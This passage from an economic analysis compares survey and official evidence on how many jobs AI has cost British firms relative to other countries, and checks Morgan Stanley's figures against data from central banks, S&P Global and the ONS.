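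All these margins are probably too small. The formula assumes that AlphaWise picked firms at random, but its respondents probably came from panels they had chosen to join. If the sample was split unevenly between countries, some would also have wider margins than others. With only 100 Japanese firms, Japan's would be 3.9 points. Several executives from one company would add less information than the same number from different companies. Interviewing more people would not correct for executives who wrongly blame AI.

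Estimates for smaller groups are even less certain. Firms with 501 to 1,000 employees had a 15% net loss, ten points worse than firms with 250 to 500. If each group contained 100 firms, the margin of error on that gap would be about 5.5 points, and the difference would probably be real. With 30 firms in each, the margin would be ten points, as large as the gap.

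## Do other surveys rank the countries in the same order?

Other surveys also find that AI has caused more job losses in Britain than in Germany, but they do not confirm the large gap between Britain and the United States. They suggest far smaller effects in every country than Morgan Stanley found.

### What changed in Morgan Stanley's second wave?

In April 2026, the second wave asked banks, professional services firms and three types of technology company the same kind of question. Pound Sterling Live reports the combined results and those for two of the five countries.

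| | First wave (%) | Second wave (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs eliminated | 11 | 12 |
| Jobs not backfilled | 12 | 15 |
| AI-related hires | 18 | 22 |
| Net job change, all countries | −4 | −5 |
| United Kingdom | −8 | −6 |
| Germany | −4 | +1 |
| Japan | −7 | Not published |
| Australia | −4 | Not published |
| United States | +2 | Not published |

Jobs lost and AI-related hires both rose by four points, so the slightly larger net loss may be mostly rounding.

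Britain again did worse than average, but by one point instead of the four in Morgan Stanley's survey, which is too little to mean much. The gap between Britain and Germany is more convincing, since it was seven points instead of four. Germany's own position was different, with its firms reporting a small gain instead of a loss in line with the average.

Morgan Stanley does not seem to have released the results for the US, Japan and Australia, but their average can be estimated from the published figures. If the five countries count equally, their results must add up to −25 percentage points. Britain and Germany together account for −5, which leaves −20 for the other three, or an average net loss of 6.7%. Because the published figures are rounded, that average could be anywhere from 5.5% to 7.8%.

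So at least one of the other three countries probably reported a larger loss than Britain. Even if the countries weren't weighted equally, those three together did worse than Britain as long as German firms made up more than a seventh of the total. This is consistent with the bank's description of the UK, which it called only "among the most impacted" across both waves.

The American gain probably disappeared too. For the US to have stayed at +2%, Japan and Australia would have needed an average net loss of 11%, far more than either reported in the first wave. An American loss would also fit the bank's later finding that US software companies and banks were cutting jobs faster.

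### What did the central banks find?

The best comparison comes from *Firm Data on AI*, for which Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, but not Japan, between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with three central banks and Macquarie University in Sydney, which all already ran regular business surveys, and asked executives in every country the same questions.

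The executives estimated how AI had affected the number of employees at their firm over the past three years and how it would do so over the next three.

| Country | Survey run by | Firms | Reporting no effect so far (%) | Effect on jobs, past three years (%) | Expected effect, next three years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Bank of England | about 1,900 | 89 | −0.14 | −1.4 |
| United States | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | about 1,000 | 89 | −0.09 | −1.2 |
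| Germany | Deutsche Bundesbank | about 2,500 | 95 | +0.07 | Smaller fall |
| Australia | Macquarie University | 602 | 81 | +0.32 | Firms evenly split |

The British number of firms is an estimate, obtained by subtracting the other three samples from the total.

British firms reported the largest loss and expected the largest future loss, as we would expect from Morgan Stanley's first wave. But American firms came a close second on both measures, although they were the only ones to report a gain in the first wave. Australian firms, which reported a 4% loss in the first wave, had the most positive result of the four.

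#### How did the answers become percentages?

Yotzov and colleagues calculated figures like −0.14% from executives' answers to a multiple-choice question. Executives chose whether AI had raised employment by more than 5%, raised it by less than 5%, made no difference, lowered it by less than 5%, or lowered it by more than 5%. The researchers counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, then took the average.

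For example, suppose 89 out of 100 equally large firms report no effect, six report a small fall, four a small rise and one a large fall:

**(−6 × 2.5 + 4 × 2.5 − 1 × 7.5) ÷ 100 = −0.125%**

This is close to the British result. The decimals make the figures look more precise than they are, because a firm that lost 1% of its jobs to AI and a firm that lost 4% both count as 2.5%.

The gap of 0.05 points between Britain and the US is too small to tell which did worse. If the answers were spread roughly as in the example, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.08 points between samples of this size. Britain's gaps with Germany (0.21 points) and Australia (0.46 points) are probably real, because each is more than three times its own margin of error, calculated the same way. The true margins are wider, however, because the averages for Britain, the US and Germany give more weight to firms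 with more employees, so a few large firms can heavily influence them.

The Australian average gives every firm the same weight, however many people it employs. Small firms tend to report better results from AI than large ones, including in Morgan Stanley's survey, so this may have made Australia's result look better. The British, American and German figures are easier to compare with each other.

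#### Are these executives more reliable?

Yotzov and colleagues know more about their respondents than outsiders know about Morgan Stanley's. Staff recruited the British and American executives by telephone and confirmed each person's position and company before adding them to the panel. The Bundesbank drew its sample from Germany's business register. The British and American executives are unpaid and take part to share their views, see the results and stay on good terms with the central bank.

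According to the paper, not paying respondents is an advantage, because paid online surveys of specific groups, such as senior executives, can attract many impostors who claim to hold the job to collect the fee. Research cited in the paper found that as many as 80% of respondents were impostors.

That warning may not apply to AlphaWise. Morgan Stanley has not said whether it paid its respondents or how it checked who they were. The 80% figure is also the top of the range. Impostors would change the ranking only if they were more common in some countries than others, or answered differently there. If they made up their answers, they would be more likely to hide real differences between countries than to create false ones.

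For about ten years, the employment growth reported by executives on the British and American panels has closely tracked official statistics in Britain and figures from the payroll company ADP in the US. This is good evidence that the executives know how many people work for them, but not that they can tell how much of the change in employment AI caused.

#### What do firms expect next?

Executives across the four countries expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that German and Australian firms may expect smaller losses because their labour markets are more regulated. Morgan Stanley's first wave gives this idea little support, since German and Australian firms lost about as many positions as British ones.

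British firms expected a fall of 0.8% in early 2025 and 1.4% by the following winter. Some of those expecting a fall also said how it would happen, with about two-thirds coming from hiring fewer people. This matches the first wave, where low hiring set British firms apart from German ones.

These are only forecasts, and McKinsey's respondents in 2025 overestimated AI-related staff cuts. The 2026 respondents were no more cautious, with 39% expecting cuts over the following year. Employees may also disagree with their bosses. About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions as the executives. On average, they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while American executives expected a fall of 1.2%.

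Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the survey twice a year. In May, the Atlanta Fed (2026) said an update involving more central banks was coming "very soon". No second international round seems to have appeared by early December.

A separate survey supports the low American figure. In the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026), American finance chiefs reported that AI had a negligible effect on employee numbers in 2025, and they did not expect it to shrink their workforces in 2026. Like the central banks' study, the survey found neither large job losses nor a 2% gain.

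### What did S&P Global find?

S&P Global added questions about AI to its Purchasing Managers' Index, a regular survey of businesses around the world, in autumn 2025. This was about the same time as Morgan Stanley's first wave, and the questions covered the same twelve months. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026), in *The AI and labor landscape 2026*, report the results as a balance:

**Balance = % of firms where AI increased staff numbers − % of firms where AI reduced them**

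The British balance of −6 points is based on the number of firms adding or cutting jobs, whereas the 6% loss that Morgan Stanley's second wave found in Britain is a share of jobs. A balance can therefore have the opposite sign from the change in jobs. If ten firms out of 100 cut one job each and four firms add five jobs each, the balance is −6, but the firms have gained ten jobs overall.

Germany's balance was −2 points, Italy's was +9 and Japan's was close to zero. S&P Global did not publish employment balances for the US or Australia. The worldwide balance was −5, down from zero a year earlier.

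Britain therefore did worse than Germany here too, and had the lowest published national figure, though other countries probably had lower ones. Germany, Italy, Japan, India and Brazil were all above the worldwide balance of −5, and Britain was only one point below it, so other countries must have pulled the average down. China and the US are possibilities. De Lima and colleagues say that more Chinese firms cut staff than added them, but don't give a number.

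Japan's result may be compatible with the 7% net job loss in Morgan Stanley's survey, though the two look very different. Only 20% of Japanese firms planned to invest in AI over the following year, compared with 51% in Britain and 64% in Germany. If the balance includes firms that don't use AI, Japan's would be close to zero even if the few Japanese firms using it were cutting a lot of jobs. This can't explain why Britain did worse than Germany, where more firms planned to invest.

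### Why are Morgan Stanley's numbers so much larger?

A British firm with 1,000 employees would have lost one or two jobs to AI in three years if it matched the central banks' average, but 80 in one year if it matched Morgan Stanley's first wave.

Morgan Stanley surveyed only firms that had used AI for at least a year, but this explains very little of the difference. About 71% of British firms in the central banks' study used AI. If the firms without AI saw no effect, the average loss among firms using AI was only about 0.2% (0.14 ÷ 0.71).

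The choice of industries doesn't explain it either. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, transport and storage was one of the two worst-affected British industries, with a loss of 0.4% over three years. But British and German transport companies in Morgan Stanley's first wave reported a loss of 3% in one year.

Another possible reason is that the central banks' method can't record very large losses. A firm that lost 30% of its jobs to AI would count as losing only 7.5%. If every British firm had chosen the worst answer, the average loss would have been 7.5%, still smaller than Morgan Stanley's 8%. But most firms said AI had made no difference, so for the true average loss to be 8%, the other 11% would have had to lose nearly three-quarters of their staff (8 ÷ 0.11 = 73).

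The two surveys also can't both be right about different parts of the economy. Suppose the kinds of firm in Morgan Stanley's first wave lost 8% of their jobs, and AI had no effect anywhere else. The national loss would be as low as 0.14% only if those firms employed just 1.75% of British workers (0.14 ÷ 8). Britain's supermarkets, hauliers, estate managers, health companies and car makers employ far more people than that, and most British firms use AI. For both surveys to be right, other firms must have added a lot of jobs because of AI, and few reported that they had.

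The most likely explanation is that the surveys asked about jobs differently. Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI's overall effect on the number of employees, and "no impact" was one of the answers. The executives Morgan Stanley surveyed divided their companies' positions between outcomes such as eliminated, not backfilled and newly hired, and reported no change for only 15% of positions. They could easily have included some ordinary staff turnover unrelated to AI, which would inflate both the jobs lost and the hires.

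This could also explain why the US stood out in only one of the surveys. If the answers included ordinary hiring and departures, the net job change would partly measure whether a firm was growing. The American firms in the sample might then have reported a gain because they were growing for other reasons, even if AI had almost no effect on their headcount. Morgan Stanley has not published its questions, so this is only a possibility.

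The central banks' figures may be too low. A busy finance chief who has never tried to work out how AI affected staffing can easily answer "no impact", and small effects in several departments can add up. But most of McKinsey's respondents also reported little or no change. If a typical change was 2.5% of a firm's jobs, S&P Global's British balance of −6 would mean a loss of about 0.15%, almost the same as the central banks' figure. The true effect was probably much closer to the central banks' estimate than to Morgan Stanley's.

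### Does Britain still come last?

The surveys use different units, so only the order of the countries within each column is comparable.

| Country | Morgan Stanley, first wave (%) | Morgan Stanley, second wave (%) | Yotzov and colleagues, past three years (%) | S&P Global balance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −8 | −6 | −0.14 | −6 |
| Japan | −7 | Not published | Not surveyed | About 0 |
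| Germany | −4 | +1 | +0.07 | −2 |
| Australia | −4 | Not published | +0.32 | Not published |
| United States | +2 | Not published | −0.09 | Not published |

Britain did worse than Germany in all four surveys. This is the most reliable finding for any pair of countries, because three organisations found it using different samples and questions. Britain also did worse than Australia in both surveys that covered the two, though the difference in weighting makes the second comparison less certain. It did worse than Japan in both surveys with a Japanese result, but the gap was only one point in the first, and the low number of Japanese firms investing in AI may explain the gap in the second.

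Britain's gap with the US is much less certain. It was the largest in Morgan Stanley's first wave, but in the central banks' study the two countries were practically level. It is therefore safer to call Britain one of the worst-affected countries than the worst affected.

Agreement between surveys would be more convincing if they didn't all rely on executives' opinions. British executives answered all of them in the year or so after the payroll tax rise. If they tend to blame AI for jobs they cut because of the tax, every survey would overstate Britain's job losses from AI, however good its sample.

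The central banks' productivity results give some reason to doubt that British executives exaggerate AI's effects in general. British, American and German firms all reported that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.24% to 0.29% over three years. If British executives were more inclined to attribute any change to AI, they should have reported a larger productivity gain as well. But they could still have blamed AI only for job losses, where it offers a convenient excuse.

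## Is a loss of this size visible in British employment statistics?

The Office for National Statistics counts employees each month from the payroll reports that British employers send to the tax authority, so the count does not depend on what executives believe about AI. It rules out an 8% loss across the whole workforce, but it could easily fail to show one at the kinds of firm that Morgan Stanley surveyed.

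### How many jobs would 8% be?

Britain had 30.3 million employees on payrolls in January 2026, according to the ONS. If AI had removed 8% of those jobs in a year, 2.4 million would have been lost. The provisional figures showed a fall of 134,000, or 0.4%, over the year to January. Pound Sterling Live reported that the figures published in April showed an annual fall of 74,000. A loss of 2.4 million would be 18 times the first fall and 33 times the second.

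Both are net figures, so AI could have removed more jobs than they show if employers added others for unrelated reasons. But if AI had removed 2.4 million jobs, employers would have had to add about 2.3 million others in a year when vacancies were falling.

Morgan Stanley's 8% job loss applies only to firms experienced in using AI in five industries, not to the whole workforce. The table shows how much this reduces the number of jobs lost, assuming that those industries employ four million people in Britain and that a third of them work for such firms.

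| If the 8% loss applied to | Employees | Jobs lost | Share of all payroll jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every employer | 30.3 million | 2.4 million | 8 |
| Every employer in the five industries | 4 million | 320,000 | 1.1 |
| Experienced AI users in the five industries | 1.3 million | 107,000 | 0.4 |

The one-third share is a guess. A quarter of all British businesses were using AI in late December 2025, according to ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the share of employees who work at a business using it would be higher, but some of the businesses using AI had only just started.

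On these assumptions, the survey result would mean a loss of about 107,000 jobs, close to the entire fall in payrolls. That would be a large effect for such a small group of firms, but not an impossible one.

Monthly payroll changes are much less reliable than annual ones. HRreview's *UK employment falls again as wage growth slows and labour market weakens* reported a fall of 43,000 in December 2025, the largest monthly drop since November 2020. The ONS revised the December fall to 6,000 when it published its January figures. EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026) gives the latest provisional figure, a fall of 34,000 in October 2026, which later revisions could also shrink.

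### What happened in the surveyed industries?

Shops and hospitality accounted for much of the fall in employment at the end of 2025, according to HRreview. Morgan Stanley's first wave included food retailers but no hotels or restaurants. Shops and restaurants employ many low-paid staff and are not known for heavy use of AI, so the job losses there suggest that employment costs mattered at least as much as AI.

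The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in November, supports this interpretation. Employment growth has fallen since early 2024 in wholesale and retail, and in accommodation and food services, which the Bank classes as less exposed to AI. The Bank thinks higher labour costs may have contributed. Its agents, regional staff who interview businesses, found that more firms than expected cut headcount in response to the minimum wage and employer national insurance.

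Morgan Stanley chose supermarkets based on how much savings would add to profits, not on how much of the work AI could do, so the Bank's classification doesn't contradict that choice.

Official industry figures can't show how much of the fall in retail jobs was due to AI. They combine firms that use AI with firms that don't, and their categories differ from Morgan Stanley's. For example, the official wholesale and retail category includes clothes shops and car dealers, and the NHS dominates the health category.

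Even a large loss at AI-using retailers might therefore be hard to see. British and German retailers in the first wave reported a combined net loss of 6% to 7%. If a third of British retail employees worked for firms like these, and employment at other retailers did not change, the industry would lose only about 2% of its jobs. The rise in labour costs could plausibly have caused a loss of similar size.

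The labour market stabilised in 2026 even as AI use kept spreading, which is some further evidence against AI as the main cause of Britain's weak job market. If it had been, we would expect hiring to have kept getting worse as more firms adopted AI. Employment grew by 0.3% in the three months to August on the official household survey, although payroll data remained weak. The Bank thinks the tax rise was by then holding back hiring less, and that a smaller minimum-wage increase had also helped.

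This isn't conclusive, because the economy also grew faster than the Bank had expected, which could have hidden some job losses from AI. Spending on AI contributed to that growth. The Bank estimates that new AI-related activity has accounted for just under a fifth of British growth since the start of 2026.

### Have vacancies fallen more in jobs that AI can do?

Job adverts have fallen faster in occupations that AI is likely to affect. Bloomberg analysed ONS data on online vacancies for its January story, which Insurance Journal reprinted. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, vacancies for jobs such as software developer and consultant had dropped by 37%, compared with 26% for other jobs.

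For every 100 adverts in 2022, there were later 63 in the exposed occupations and 74 in the others. The exposed occupations therefore had about 15% fewer adverts than if they had declined at the same rate as the others (63 ÷ 74 = 0.85). AI might explain that difference, but adverts also fell by 26% in the occupations that AI is less likely to affect, compared with 37% in the exposed ones.

Some of the difference probably has other causes. Many technology companies recruited heavily after the pandemic, so 2022 was an unusually high starting point for software jobs, and interest rates were rising by the time ChatGPT appeared. Egan describes a study by Henseke and colleagues which found that, by mid-2025, British job postings in AI-exposed occupations were 5.5% lower than they would have been if the trends from before ChatGPT had continued. The two calculations cover different dates and use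 different comparisons, but the smaller figure suggests that Bloomberg's overstates AI's effect.

Bloomberg also looked at vacancies by industry, which had fallen by about half a million in total since 2022. A fifth of that decline was in sectors likely to be affected by AI, such as IT, administrative services, and professional and technical activities, and the remaining 400,000 or so was in other sectors.

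Vacancies have continued to fall, to 690,000 in August to October 2026, the fewest since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes. The ONS said the latest decline was mainly at smaller businesses. This counts against AI being the main cause, because small firms use it least. In June, 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more, according to the ONS.

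Even a perfect measure of vacancies could not confirm the 8% figure, because it would count the jobs employers want to fill rather than the total number they have. A firm advertises less when it leaves jobs empty, but also when fewer of its staff resign. Bloomberg's exposed occupations are also a poor match for the supermarkets and hauliers in the first wave. Its analysis is better evidence that British firms are hiring less for certain office jobs, which is at least consistent with the low hiring in Morgan Stanley's survey.

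### What did the Bank of England find in November 2026?

The Bank of England considered three explanations for why British output had grown faster than employment since early 2024:

- Firms had kept more staff than they needed when workers were scarce in 2022 and 2023, and were now managing with fewer.
- Higher labour costs had reduced the number of low-paid jobs. These jobs tend to produce less per worker, so losing them raises the average.
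- AI had made workers more productive, and some firms had hired fewer people as a result.

It concluded that much of the change came from the first. Employment growth had weakened across many industries, whereas an AI effect should have been strongest in the industries that use AI most. Productivity growth had picked up in information and communication, which is heavily exposed to AI, but it had not exceeded its pre-pandemic average.

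Firms on the Decision Maker Panel still reported that AI had almost no effect on total employment. They estimated that it had raised productivity by around 0.5% over three years, which the Bank translates into 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Even if every employer in Britain had made the same gain and used all of it to employ fewer people, the loss would be only 30,000 to 60,000 jobs a year.

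Businesses told the Bank's agents that adopting AI made firms less likely to hire or to replace people who left, but not much more likely to dismiss anyone. This is closer to Morgan Stanley's account, and Fletcher described Britain's result in much the same way.

Firms can hire less without much effect on total employment. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 150 of them leave each year. If it leaves three of those jobs unfilled because of AI, its headcount falls by 0.3%, and three new jobs elsewhere in the company would cancel the loss. People looking for the kind of job left unfilled would still find fewer openings. The agents' reports are therefore compatible with an effect near zero. They don't give a number, so they can't support a figure as large as 8%.

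### How many AI users have cut staff?

Very few British businesses said AI had reduced their overall headcount in a June 2026 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). About half reported no effect, and many others were unsure or said the question did not apply. Reductions were most common among medium-sized businesses, at just under 7%.

The ONS also looked separately at businesses that used AI to improve their operations, the most common purpose. Among these firms:

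- 63% reported no change in headcount
- 6% reported a decrease
- 1% reported an increase

The other 30% gave no clear answer. Among the rest, about 8.6% of firms (6 ÷ 70) had reduced their headcount. If all the firms were the same size, those making cuts would have had to shed more than 90% of their employees to produce an average loss of 8%.

The ONS survey also has weaknesses. Firms answer voluntarily, and the ONS classes the results as "official statistics in development". Most of the businesses that reported using AI used it lightly. Among those with ten or more employees, only 10% said they used it extensively, and 15% said more than half their staff used it in their daily work. The firms Morgan Stanley surveyed had more experience with AI, so they may have been further along in adopting it.

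But other surveys of British employers found equally small effects. In the British Chambers of Commerce survey, 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86% said job roles were unchanged, according to *Major jump in tech adoption*, from the University of Essex's Institute for Social and Economic Research. Rob Wood and Elliott Jordan-Doak of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics reviewed the ONS and Bank of England surveys and saw no "material headcount reductions". They described the share of firms cutting jobs because of AI as "low and stable", as quoted in City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned*.

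#### Did AI create jobs at most firms?

In August 2026 Lloyds, a large British bank, announced that 54% of British businesses in its survey said AI had created new jobs, which seems to be the opposite of Morgan Stanley's result. ARY News' *AI creates new jobs in over half of UK firms* (2026) reports that Lloyds surveyed 1,200 businesses but did not say whether other jobs had disappeared at the same time.

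That omission makes the result much less informative. A firm that hired one AI specialist and left ten other jobs empty would count towards the 54%. Lloyds and Morgan Stanley could therefore both be right, since British firms in Morgan Stanley's survey also reported many AI-related hires, though they reported more losses than hires.

The 54% is also hard to reconcile with the Lloyds survey's finding that only 61% of businesses used AI. If the 54% refers to all 1,200 businesses, and only AI users could say yes, almost nine in ten users must have reported creating jobs (54 ÷ 61 = 89%). If it refers only to users, the share of all businesses is about a third.

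Lloyds' figure is far above the 1% of firms in the ONS survey that reported a larger headcount. Some firms probably counted a new role that an existing employee took on, such as an office manager who became the "AI lead". Others may have hired someone new while losing staff elsewhere. Lloyds' result is evidence that AI is creating new kinds of work in Britain, but it doesn't show that the number of jobs has grown.

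### How many British firms expect to cut jobs?

Firms expect AI to have a larger effect than it has so far. In a Deloitte survey, 52% of finance chiefs at large British companies expected to reduce headcount because of AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026).

Deloitte surveyed only 66 people, so 52% is about 34 of them. If they were a random sample of finance chiefs, the margin of error would be:

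**1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 66) = 12 percentage points**

The true share could plausibly be from 40% to 64%, so a headline of "more than half" could be wrong. Of the 66 companies, 37 were in the FTSE 100 or FTSE 250, the indexes of the largest companies on the London stock market, so the answers are limited evidence about small firms. They also don't show how many jobs would be lost.

The effect might still be small because many firms have yet to make most of the changes they ultimately expect from AI. About two-thirds of Deloitte's respondents said they had made only a quarter of them. But only a third thought AI would help raise profit margins over the next year, which is surprising if so many expected to need fewer staff. Some may expect the cost of AI to use up the savings, or may have less definite plans for job cuts than their answers imply.

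The Decision Maker Panel gives a better idea of the possible scale. Its firms expect AI to raise productivity growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year over the next three years, with roughly half of that coming from slower employment growth. Across all 30.3 million employees, that slowdown would mean about 136,000 fewer jobs each year than there would otherwise be. This would be noticeable, since it is about as large as the whole fall in payrolls over the year to January 2026. At that rate, the loss would still take almost 18 years to reach 2.4 million.

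McKinsey's surveys showed that employers have overestimated such cuts before. But AI has improved quickly since then, so past overestimates may be a poor guide to 2027.

### Why do Morgan Stanley's economists see little disruption?

Morgan Stanley's economists reported much less disruption than its survey results might suggest. *AI and Jobs* (2026), which the bank published in April, found "little evidence of broad-based job losses". Two weeks later the bank's chief economist, Carpenter (2026), said in a podcast episode, also called *AI and Jobs*, that broad indicators showed "remarkably little disruption".

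The economists' evidence was mostly American. Unemployment among workers aged 22 to 27 had risen most since 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accountants and analysts. But the pattern was weaker when they used the bank's own measures of which jobs AI can automate. Employment remained strong even in American industries with high exposure, which had raised productivity mainly by producing more rather than by cutting working hours.

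This fits the survey better than it first appears, because American firms in the first wave reported a net gain in jobs. The economists did not test the British result.

The survey also covered only firms that already used AI, while the economists looked at everyone who works. If a supermarket leaves a buyer's job empty because of AI, it has lost a job, but total employment doesn't fall if the person who would have taken that job finds work at a building company instead.

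Carpenter explained why this could happen on a large scale. Companies that produce more with the same staff earn more, and their owners and employees spend some of the extra income, which creates work elsewhere. AI also creates new tasks inside companies. If unemployment rises anyway, central banks can lower interest rates to encourage spending, and governments can cut taxes or spend more.

One of these remedies, cutting interest rates, would be difficult in Britain while inflation is high. The Bank of England raised its rate to 4% in November 2026 because higher energy prices were pushing up inflation, which it expects to reach around 5% by the middle of 2027. Carpenter thought the main risk was that AI could remove jobs faster than the economy creates new ones.

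The bank found in November that employment was falling in the most exposed American industries, which suggests that the reassuring view from the spring may already need some revision.

The economists and the survey team can both be right, because a small group of firms can lose many jobs while the wider economy loses few. But the survey team could still be wrong about Britain, since national statistics would look much the same if AI-using firms had lost 1% of their jobs instead of 8%. The other surveys of British employers suggest that the smaller loss is more likely.
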